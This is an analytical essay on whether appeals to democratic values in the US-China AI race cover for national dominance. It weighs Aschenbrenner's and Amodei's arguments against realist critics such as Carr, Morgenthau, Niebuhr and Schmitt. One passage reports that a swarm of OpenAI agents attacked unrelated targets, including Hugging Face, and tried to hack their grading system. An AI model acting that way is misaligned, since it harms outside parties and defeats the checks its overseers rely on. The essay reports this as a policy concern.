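# The charge that appeals to democratic values are cover for national dominance through AI

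## The framing and the charge against it

The democracy-versus-autocracy framing presents competition over artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between free and authoritarian systems of government. American officials, companies and commentators use it most, nearly always with China on the authoritarian side. They conclude from it that democracies, led by the United States, must build the most powerful AI before autocracies do. Critics charge that this appeal to democracy is cover for one nation's dominance. Cover here means a stated value that hides, excuses or advances an interest it does not justify, even if the speaker is completely sincere.

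In 2021 Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* introduced the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body Congress had created, with the claim that "The AI competition is also a values competition." In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a policy paper whose summary begins: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The investor Marc Andreessen put it more bluntly in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the United States and the West do not. His sentence refers to a country and its allies but doesn't mention democracy. People often treat the three statements as the same idea, and much of the dispute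 is about whether they are.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions differ in emphasis. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, defines AGI as the ability to replace human cognitive labour, which focuses on jobs and output more than test scores.

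Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers also include self-improvement in the definition. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, for instance, defines superintelligence as a self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds across virtually all domains. This reflects the usual account of how AGI would become superintelligence, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors and each generation does it better than the last.

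A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The argument that AI could confer one is that progress in AI feeds further progress. Anthropic argues that developers with more compute (the chips on which they train and run models) can run more experiments, find better algorithms, and use the resulting models to help build the next ones, so an early lead widens. It also expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and thinks a state could deploy a new military capability within weeks.

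It is far from clear that all this amounts to domination. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. An article in The Cipher Brief denies that any single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects on historical grounds in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and that its main effects came through communication, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. Ding allows that AI might differ if it starts to speed up its own development, though he doubts that organisations can restructure fast enough to use it. History is decent evidence about how organisations absorb a technology, but weaker evidence when the technology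 could do some of that work itself.

This possibility makes a system's goals matter more. People can normally survive a foreign government's partiality to its own citizens because their own governments favour them in turn, and because they can bargain, form alliances, withhold trade or build a rival technology. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage would face none of those checks. Its choices, and the goals its engineers had given the superintelligence, would determine how much anyone else's interests counted, perhaps with no later chance to correct a mistake.

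Both sides start from the idea that AI could give whoever holds it an advantage that other states could not resist. Defenders of a democratic lead infer that the holder should be a democracy. Critics point out that a democracy answers to its own voters, and ask what protects everyone else. If no such advantage is attainable, both positions are somewhat weaker, because an AI that puts one nation first would then be a stronger tool of ordinary foreign policy, and other states could still push back.

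### From Beijing's 2017 plan to late 2026

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to match the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage. It also listed what China lacked, including original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

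The plan is framed in terms of national competitiveness and rejuvenation. It credits the socialist system with the ability to concentrate resources on large undertakings, but it does not describe a struggle between forms of government. In one passage that bears on later American fears, the State Council hoped that AI would help officials promptly grasp "group cognition and psychological changes" and so maintain social stability.

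American defence and technology circles took notice at once, according to Transformer. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in the magazine *Wired*. The paper interprets the phrase as a case of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Objections to this kind of rhetoric appeared the same year. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race, and warned that the risks of the rhetoric included corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

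The 2021 report of the commission (NSCAI) gave the framing an official American form. Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI a chilling precedent and said the United States must win the part of the competition that was sharpening its rivalry with China. But they were more careful than many who came after them. They wanted countries to race together toward goods such as vaccines, and they admitted that technology had fuelled extremism at home, so a democratic outcome was not guaranteed. NSCAI also proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies and partners that would develop technology according to democratic norms and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. As written, this proposal would give the lead to a group of countries rather than to the United States alone.

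AI companies then took up the language. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each used it in a full argument for reaching very powerful AI first. The same year, a congressional commission proposed a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive set out steps by which "democratic AI" could prevail over "authoritarian AI" (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Fox News in January 2025 that the contest with China was "really like a zero-sum race".

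Two months later Lehane (2025) submitted OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan. The submission opens by citing an executive order that commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance". A few lines later, Lehane presents dominance and democracy as if they were one aim, offering a plan for American-led AI "built on democratic principles" to keep prevailing over the Chinese Communist Party's AI.

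That May, OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they direct AI, limits on governments' use of AI to amass control, and a free market. The definition accompanied a programme to help other countries build data centres. OpenAI expected partner countries, in turn, to invest in "continued US-led AI leadership".

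The White House has often argued for American dominance in AI without appealing to democratic values. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describes a race for "global dominance" whose winner will set world standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. President Trump put it more plainly on a visit to Ireland in September 2026. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* reports that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". A leader who announces dominance as the goal is not using democracy as cover for it, so the charge fits companies and commentators better than it fits statements like these. A president's candour may still affect how foreigners interpret what the companies say.

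More cautious forms of the framing were still in use at the end of 2026. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

### Three claims inside one charge

Critics tend to state their charge in one breath. It contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

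1. **The framing licenses self-favouring goals.** A self-favouring goal ranks one nation's interests above everyone else's, and either an AI system or the project that builds it can have one. On this claim, people move from "a democracy should lead" to "the AI should put our country first", and the universal appeal of freedom makes the second statement seem as well supported as the first.
2. **It sidelines non-citizens.** These are the people whom a state's AI affects and who have no vote in that state, including the populations of rival states. On this claim, talk of democratic control draws attention to the voters who would have a say and away from the much larger number who would not.
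3. **It rationalizes racing.** If defeat means tyranny, then caution looks like surrender, and a dangerous pace starts to look like a duty. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in an order on military AI from which Homeland Security News Wire quotes, asserted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue.

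Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose two blocs each set out in good faith to build an AI that serves all of humanity equally, and each hurries because it distrusts the other. Neither bloc has adopted a goal that favours itself or overlooked people in other countries, but both face the same pressure to skip tests. Or suppose one country is so far ahead that it can take its time. It can still instruct its system to put its own citizens first.

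The first two claims are harder to distinguish. One is about the goal, and the other is about whose interests a government considers when setting it. A government could set an impartial goal for the whole world without consulting any foreigners, or it could consult them, weigh how its plans would harm them, and still decide in favor of its own people.

Keeping the claims separate also shows how much each reply achieves. Buchanan's proposal answers the third claim, since a comfortable lead might allow time for safety work, but it leaves open whom the resulting system would serve. Anthropic writes that it respects the Chinese people and does not seek to undermine their interests. That addresses the second claim, but nobody in China can enforce a company's assurance. Amodei told an interviewer in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company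 could, and that some combination of democratically elected governments might oversee it jointly. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces the exchange. Joint oversight would weaken the first claim considerably, but people outside those democracies would be no better represented than before.

### Who the critics are

Three partly overlapping groups of critics make this charge. International-relations scholars object that the framing misunderstands how technology becomes national power and gives rivals reason to respond in kind. Ding adds in ChinAI that Anthropic offers only two futures, American leadership or entrenched authoritarian rule, even though companies already mix American and Chinese components. For example, the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

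AI safety writers, who worry about harm from advanced systems and especially about humans losing control of them, object that a race leaves too little time to make such systems safe, whoever wins. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's March 2025 submission "went full jingoism in the first paragraph".

Commentators in the Global South (a loose name for the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) object that describing AI as a contest between the two leading powers treats everyone else as a market or a prize. Lehane gave this objection some support when he proposed that Washington think of the entire world, less China and its few allies, as a "Total Addressable Market" for American AI. A review by He and Heeks of policy documents and 62 academic publications also found that the two-sided picture may misrepresent where AI capabilities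 lie, and called for research on the strategies of third countries. Because the reviewers searched for the phrase "AI cold war", they probably found more critics of the rivalry than a broader search would have. The review is therefore a better guide to what the objections are than to how many scholars share them.

Many of these critics say they prefer democracy to autocracy. Ding thinks people should be concerned about AI and surveillance, and has covered the subject for years. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that accuses industry of using talk of an AI race to fend off regulation, grants that the Chinese government's record of surveillance is well documented. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, goes further in *The Race to What?* (2026), agreeing that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues and that democracies need enough strength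 to deter aggression. He disagrees with Amodei about what follows, and asks how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage.

The October 2026 Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* dismisses the China threat as a performance by executives and officials to justify an unpopular build-out of AI. Critics more commonly accept that it is better to live under an elected government than an unelected one, but dispute that this justifies an American lead, the greatest possible speed, or an AI that serves Americans first. A few critics turn the preference for democracy against the companies. *Obsolete* argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin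 by deciding whether to build AGI at all, and that nobody has voted on that.

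## The argument that democracies should build superintelligence first

If there is a good argument for a democratic lead, people who appeal to democracy may mean what they say, and to that extent the charge of cover fails. The best-known versions come from people who have worked at the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner published his in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series Situational Awareness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Who will control the future of AI?* in the Washington Post in July 2024. Amodei has made the case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which he also asks AI companies to slow down.

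None of them sets the argument out as a list, but their shared reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence, or something close to it, is coming soon.
2. The first state to hold it may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An autocracy would use it to make repression permanent.
4. Elections, courts and a free press restrain a democracy from doing the same.
5. If democracies alone hold back, an autocracy will take the lead.

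Therefore democracies should build superintelligence first.

Altman mostly states the conclusion. He writes that rapid progress in AI presents a strategic choice about what kind of world people will live in, and he complained in an interview with Axios (2024) that Washington wasn't taking this seriously enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, he gives one supporting reason, which is that the American system leaves room for research and innovation. That may explain why a democracy would win, but it doesn't show why anyone should want it to. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, unlike Altman, give evidence on the premises themselves.

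### How soon, and how large an advantage

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for something close to superintelligence. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away and would very likely arrive within the next few.

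Part of his evidence is scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. He says that models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier and were now making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

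The rest of Amodei's evidence concerns a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, and he thought that within a year or two one generation of models might build the next without human help. By September he believed that this loop had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer.

Aschenbrenner forecasts by counting tenfold increases in effective compute, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Effective compute combines the raw computing power behind a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks better algorithms probably account for at least half of AI progress.

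The trend so far is well documented, but as Amodei himself says, it is less clear whether it will continue until AI surpasses people at nearly everything. Much of his evidence for the feedback loop comes from his own company.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead could be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology such as guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

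He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

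The Gulf War is decent evidence that a gap of a few decades in weapons can decide a conventional war. But it offers no evidence that a century of progress can be compressed into a decade, which has no precedent. The coalition had also spent those decades building its weapons and training with them, so Aschenbrenner's argument requires factories to speed up nearly as much as laboratories. He expects this to happen once robots can do the work, though he grants that frictions could slow it.

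Amodei makes a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. He thinks nobody can be confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, though he isn't sure it would fail. An AI system might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Or a state might take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. His argument requires only that a decisive advantage be reasonably likely and that the harm be great enough.

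### Why the holder's form of government matters

Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to carry out inhumane orders. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and an AI system that reads all electronic communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personalised propaganda could influence people over many years. Aschenbrenner adds that a ruler could program robotic soldiers and police to obey him perfectly, which would end the danger of coups and revolts. He thinks such a dictatorship could be permanent, unlike those of the past.

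Both men support the prediction with China's record. Aschenbrenner lists the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, censorship of text messages, and police pressure on families whose children protest abroad. Amodei points out that the Chinese government has already used AI surveillance against Uyghurs and that it exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. This is strong evidence about how the government would use better AI at home, since it would be continuing an existing practice, but weaker evidence that it would attempt conquest. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even with superintelligence. But he thinks the history of comparable dictators makes it unwise to rely on that.

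Amodei also worries about a world in which several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, because each could still repress its own people. So a democracy could build superintelligence first and still not protect anyone in China. To protect people there, democracies would also have to prevent the Chinese government from getting comparable AI, or be strong enough to stop its abuses.

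The case for trusting a democracy gets less attention than the case against trusting an autocracy. Aschenbrenner says his concern isn't just that "our values are better", and that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He argues that free societies can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes, whereas a dictator with superintelligence could lock in one set of values forever. He also says it would be hard for anyone to resist using such power to crush opposition, and he places his hope for democracies in the constitutional limits that the American founders designed.

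Amodei is more worried about those limits. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to bypass these safeguards, some of which he says are already eroding. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among actors who might misuse AI to seize power and democracies with strong AI second, ahead of both other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies.

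As one example, he thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could previously have made sense of so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He wants new civil liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He wants great caution with autonomous weapons, and possibly oversight from outside the executive branch, because he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

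AI is dangerous in a dictatorship because it lets the ruler govern without many people's cooperation, and the same ability weakens the restraints on an elected government. Amodei's confidence in democracies depends partly on reforms they have yet to make. The argument can still hold, because it only requires that a democracy be less likely than an autocracy to abuse superintelligence. A country with working courts, opposition parties and newspapers at least starts from a better position.

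### Whether restraint would hand over the lead

In 2024 Aschenbrenner warned against complacency about China. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent in performance per dollar. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. Western companies had better algorithms, and he thought this advantage might soon be equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But security at American laboratories was so poor that he expected China to steal the algorithms.

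Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei thought a treaty would easily solve the problem. Aschenbrenner argued that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each side would then have a strong reason to break an agreement and to suspect the other of breaking it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to convince them to stop without a means of enforcement.

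These are good arguments against stopping alone, but they don't show that a slower pace would lose the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers can read about promising techniques, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

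ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the inputs of American companies, such as their computing power, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer safety tests would probably not narrow the real gap and might widen it. These are estimates for untried policies, but they suggest that "restraint" is too broad a term, since a long halt could well give China the lead and a modest slowdown might not.

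### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei turned the argument into a plan he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips and the machines that make them, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to the same equipment. It would use the resulting lead to seek "robust military superiority". It would also offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. Mateusz quotes this passage in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who attacks the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also uses the term "entente".

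The steps depend on one another. Fast scaling alone gives only a short lead if rivals can buy the same chips, and other states have little reason to accept the coalition's offer unless it includes something they can't get elsewhere. In his January essay, Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He argues that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years, so export controls would matter most during that period. He compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

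Aschenbrenner offers a precedent for the last step. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for their joining a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, which it backed with military power. He thinks a democratic alliance could enforce safety rules for superintelligence in the same way. He also thinks the US government should run the development effort itself, in what he calls "The Project".

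Altman's article proposes a looser version of the same plan, with strong security, more infrastructure, commercial diplomacy and new models for global norms. He says the security measures should ensure that "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models", which Lockwood quotes in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*.

Mateusz points out that advocates of racing rarely speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", but argues that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe the same thing in other words. That is clearly true of Aschenbrenner, who expects "complete dominance". Amodei's aims sound more modest. In January he wanted a coalition that could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. But a coalition that could make a nuclear-armed government change how it treats its own citizens would have a nearly decisive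 advantage, so the difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds.

In the January essay, Amodei also put more conditions on the coalition's power. He wanted democracies to accept limits on their own use of AI and then build an international taboo against its worst uses. He suggested treating some large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity.

### Slowing down while keeping a lead

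Aschenbrenner had already argued in 2024 that a lead is valuable for safety. With a two-year lead, a democratic alliance could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were trustworthy, or move computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. With a lead of only two months, he expected it to race ahead for fear of China. Amodei took up the same idea in January. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but thought that chip controls could delay autocracies by a few years and give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

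By September Amodei had concluded that companies must slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that he had seen it accelerate since the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

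Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The plan does not involve halting training. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

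According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore backs limits on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stronger protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Slowing down is compatible with keeping the lead, because the gap stays the same if China slows as much as the democracies do.

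Suppose, however, that the United States delays its most powerful models by 12 to 24 months. If ChinaTalk is right that China is six to seven months behind, the existing lead would cover only about half of the shorter delay. China would have to slow by at least five or six months for the United States to stay level, and by at least 12 for it to keep its present lead. Some of that slowdown would happen automatically, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The rest would have to come from tighter controls or an agreement with China. In January, Amodei didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. His September plan is coherent, but it probably requires either chip controls to work very well or his last and hardest step to succeed.

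### Which premises the conclusion needs

Most of the argument is empirical. It depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether it would give its first holder a decisive advantage, and whether China would overtake a slower United States. It also depends on what each kind of government would do with superintelligence, which is much harder to test in advance.

The moral premises are mostly unstated. One is that permanent repression would be so bad that preventing it justifies considerable danger, including the danger of building superintelligence quickly. Another is that a decisive US advantage would be good, other things being equal. Mateusz calls this the "beneficial US hegemony thesis" and says advocates either implicitly assume American values are superior or don't care what is good for other countries. This seems unfair to Aschenbrenner, who defends democracy because he is uncertain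 about values. But he doesn't explain why a system that lets Americans correct their government's mistakes would also correct the mistakes that government makes abroad.

The conclusion could still hold without the short timeline. If superintelligence were 30 years away, it would still matter who built it first, but there would be much less reason to hurry. The argument depends more on the possibility of a decisive advantage, because without one, being first would be just one more military asset. It also needs the contrast between governments, because if AI freed an elected president from courts and voters as thoroughly as it would free a dictator from his generals, there would be little reason to prefer the president.

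Only the claim that autocracies would go ahead even if democracies held back rules out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence for a long time. The rest of the argument compares a democratic winner with an autocratic one. If autocracies would agree to wait, and others could check that they were waiting, a democratic lead might no longer be the best option, even for someone who accepts every other premise.

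The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the winner can control what it builds, because a democracy that loses control of its superintelligence hasn't protected anyone from tyranny. Amodei acknowledges that careful development is in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian countries.

Even if all the premises are true, they establish only who should build superintelligence, not whom it should serve. Amodei would share the benefits with countries that support the coalition, and Aschenbrenner wants to let "radically different values flourish". A coalition could do both and still build an AI that puts its own citizens first whenever their interests conflict with other people's.

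## How an appeal to universal values can serve one nation's interest

The suspicion that a nation will serve itself while claiming to speak for everyone is much older than AI. Four twentieth-century writers developed it in detail: the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr, the American international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, and the German jurist Carl Schmitt. They disagreed on much, including whether liberal democracy was worth defending, but each described a way universal language can advance a particular interest. Each account also has a weakness that today's critics of AI policy can repeat.

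### Carr and the harmony of interests

Carr's main target in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) was the doctrine of the harmony of interests, which holds that what is good for a whole community is also good for each of its members. Laissez-faire economists had popularised the idea, and Carr thought that statesmen after the First World War had wrongly applied it to relations between countries.

Carr's clearest example was peace. Nearly every government wants peace, but some want to keep the existing order without a war, while others want to change it without one. When a satisfied power calls for peace, it is also calling for an order in which it is already dominant. A government that objects to the terms then seems to object to peace itself. Carr was just as suspicious of free trade, disarmament and collective security. Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, summarises Carr's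 view of them as the ideology of satisfied classes and nations.

People can make such appeals without lying. Carr wrote that privileged groups invoke the harmony of interests "in perfect sincerity" (quoted in Domsalla, *The Twenty Years’ Crisis Precis*). That seems plausible, since people who do well under an order have plenty of first-hand evidence that it works.

If supposedly universal principles only reflect somebody's interest, as Carr argued, so do the principles by which he condemned the satisfied powers. He admitted that consistent realism leaves no room for moral judgement and gives no grounds for action. Norman Angell, one of the writers he attacked, called the book "sophisticated moral nihilism", though *myth of the first great debate* records that he also credited Carr with making his opponents re-examine their beliefs. The reviewer in *The Vices of Integrity*, a London Review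 of Books piece, thought Carr in effect assumed that whatever had happened was both inevitable and right.

Carr himself advised appeasing Germany. Wilson points out that Carr gave Hitler the benefit of the doubt and was harsh towards Western statesmen, and that both judgments soon looked rash. Someone who distrusts every Western principle can still be naive about the West's opponents. Wilson also finds a more defensible version of Carr's view in the book, which is that universal claims can be valid, but one should always look for the interests behind them.

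### Morgenthau and Niebuhr on national self-deception

Morgenthau (1978), in *Politics Among Nations*, wrote that all nations are tempted to "clothe their own particular aspirations and actions in the moral purposes of the universe". He agreed that nations are subject to moral law, but objected to a government's certainty that the law is on its side. He considered such certainty a form of pride, and dangerous because crusaders lose their judgement and can destroy whole nations. His remedy was to think of every state, including one's own, as pursuing its interest in power. People who do this can judge other nations as they judge their own, and respect other nations' interests while protecting their own nation's.

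One of Morgenthau's examples was the Western debate over whether to deal with the Communist government of China. He took it for granted that this government's nature and policies violated Western moral principles, but he argued that whether to deal with it depended on the interests and power of each side. Similarly, in the AI debate, China's record of repression is real, but it doesn't by itself show that the United States must build superintelligence first.

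Morgenthau's approach can hide important differences between states. He himself distinguished power under "constitutional safeguards", as in Western democracies, from "untamed and barbaric force". Defenders of a democratic lead in AI rely on the same distinction, so his theory doesn't refute them. His idea of interest is also flexible enough to fit almost any policy in hindsight, and he could explain the exceptions as lapses in rationality.

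It would be unfair, though, to call Morgenthau indifferent to morality, and Cristol (2009) argues against that common reading in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*. Morgenthau himself remarked, in a passage quoted in Lebow's *The Tragic Vision of Politics*, that probing a nation's moral pretensions makes a theorist look "indifferent to all truth and morality".

Niebuhr tried to explain why a nation fails to notice that it is confusing its aims with morality. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), he traced American self-confidence to two founding traditions. The Calvinists of New England believed they were building a purer church, and Thomas Jefferson's circle believed America had escaped Europe's tyranny and vices. Both concluded that God had chosen the nation to make a new beginning for mankind. People who grow up with this belief can hardly imagine anyone thinking ill of their country, so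 they attribute criticism to malice. Niebuhr thought that nations find it harder than individuals to see their own faults, "and individuals find it difficult enough" (quoted in *The Irony of American History*, London Review of Books).

First Things' *American Ironies* quotes Niebuhr's remark that Americans are hurt when Asians call them imperialistic, since "by definition" they are not. Niebuhr noticed the same phrase in the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin, who said that rivalry between communist states was impossible by definition because capitalism causes wars. In both cases, people infer how a country behaves from how they classify it, so no evidence about its behaviour can change their minds. The phrase "democratic AI" could have the same effect.

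Niebuhr thought the United States really was defending freedom against tyranny in the Cold War and had to use its power. But he feared that the winner would govern the world from one centre, and he expected that such rule "would almost certainly violate basic standards of justice". He had a war with atomic bombs in mind, but his worry applies just as well to a decisive strategic advantage in AI. He argued that the distribution of power inside a democracy stops any "group of world savers" from gaining a monopoly, but there would be no such distribution between the victor and the rest of the world.

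Niebuhr's diagnosis applies to everyone, so it is less useful as an accusation. If all power involves self-interest, finding some in an American policy doesn't show that the policy is worse than any other. A writer in First Things rejects the premise and compares it to the question of whether anyone can truly give a gift. Niebuhr called America's sense of responsibility to the world a virtue, even though it came partly from prudence. A government can also admit to mixed motives without changing its plans.

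### Schmitt and wars for humanity

Carr, Morgenthau and Niebuhr were mostly concerned with how universal language affects the people who use it, while Schmitt, in *The Concept of the Political*, was more concerned with how it affects their enemies. He defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, and argued that because humanity has no enemy, no war can really be humanity's war. In his view, a state that claims to fight for humanity is trying to "usurp a universal concept" and deny it to its opponent, as states also do with peace, justice and civilisation. The opponent then becomes an outlaw from humanity, against whom extreme cruelty seems permissible.

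Schmitt also imagined a world unified by economics and technology, and asked who would hold the "frightening power" this implied. He rejected the answer that things would administer themselves. He was equally suspicious of appeals to a higher law, because in practice they give power to whoever decides what that law requires. A superintelligence with "democratic values" would raise the same problem, since someone would have to choose the values and decide how the system should apply them.

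But Schmitt's alternative was no better. He claimed that only a real threat to a people's way of life, not any norm or ideal, can justify killing in war, and that each people decides for itself whether it faces such a threat. On this view, a government that believed Chinese AI threatened its existence would need no other justification for acting against China, and no outsider could tell it that it was wrong.

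Schmitt's warning about cruelty is also only partly right, because governments can treat their enemies as less than human without universal language. The Nazis committed their worst crimes in the name of one race. Schmitt supported them, which is the main reason his work is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. The American Interest (2005) condemns his "learned apology for the Nuremberg race laws".

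### Four meanings of "cover"

Schmitt adapted a saying from the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". This sounds like an accusation of lying, whereas Carr was describing people who mean what they say. Critics who call democratic language "cover" can mean either of these, or something else, and each claim needs different evidence.

The simplest way an appeal to universal values can serve one nation's interest is as a lie. Suppose an executive tells Congress that American AI must win for the sake of democracy but privately cares only about market share. To show this, a critic needs evidence of what the executive thinks, such as an internal memo, a colleague's testimony or a contradictory story told to investors. This evidence is rare, and failing to find it doesn't prove that the executive is honest.

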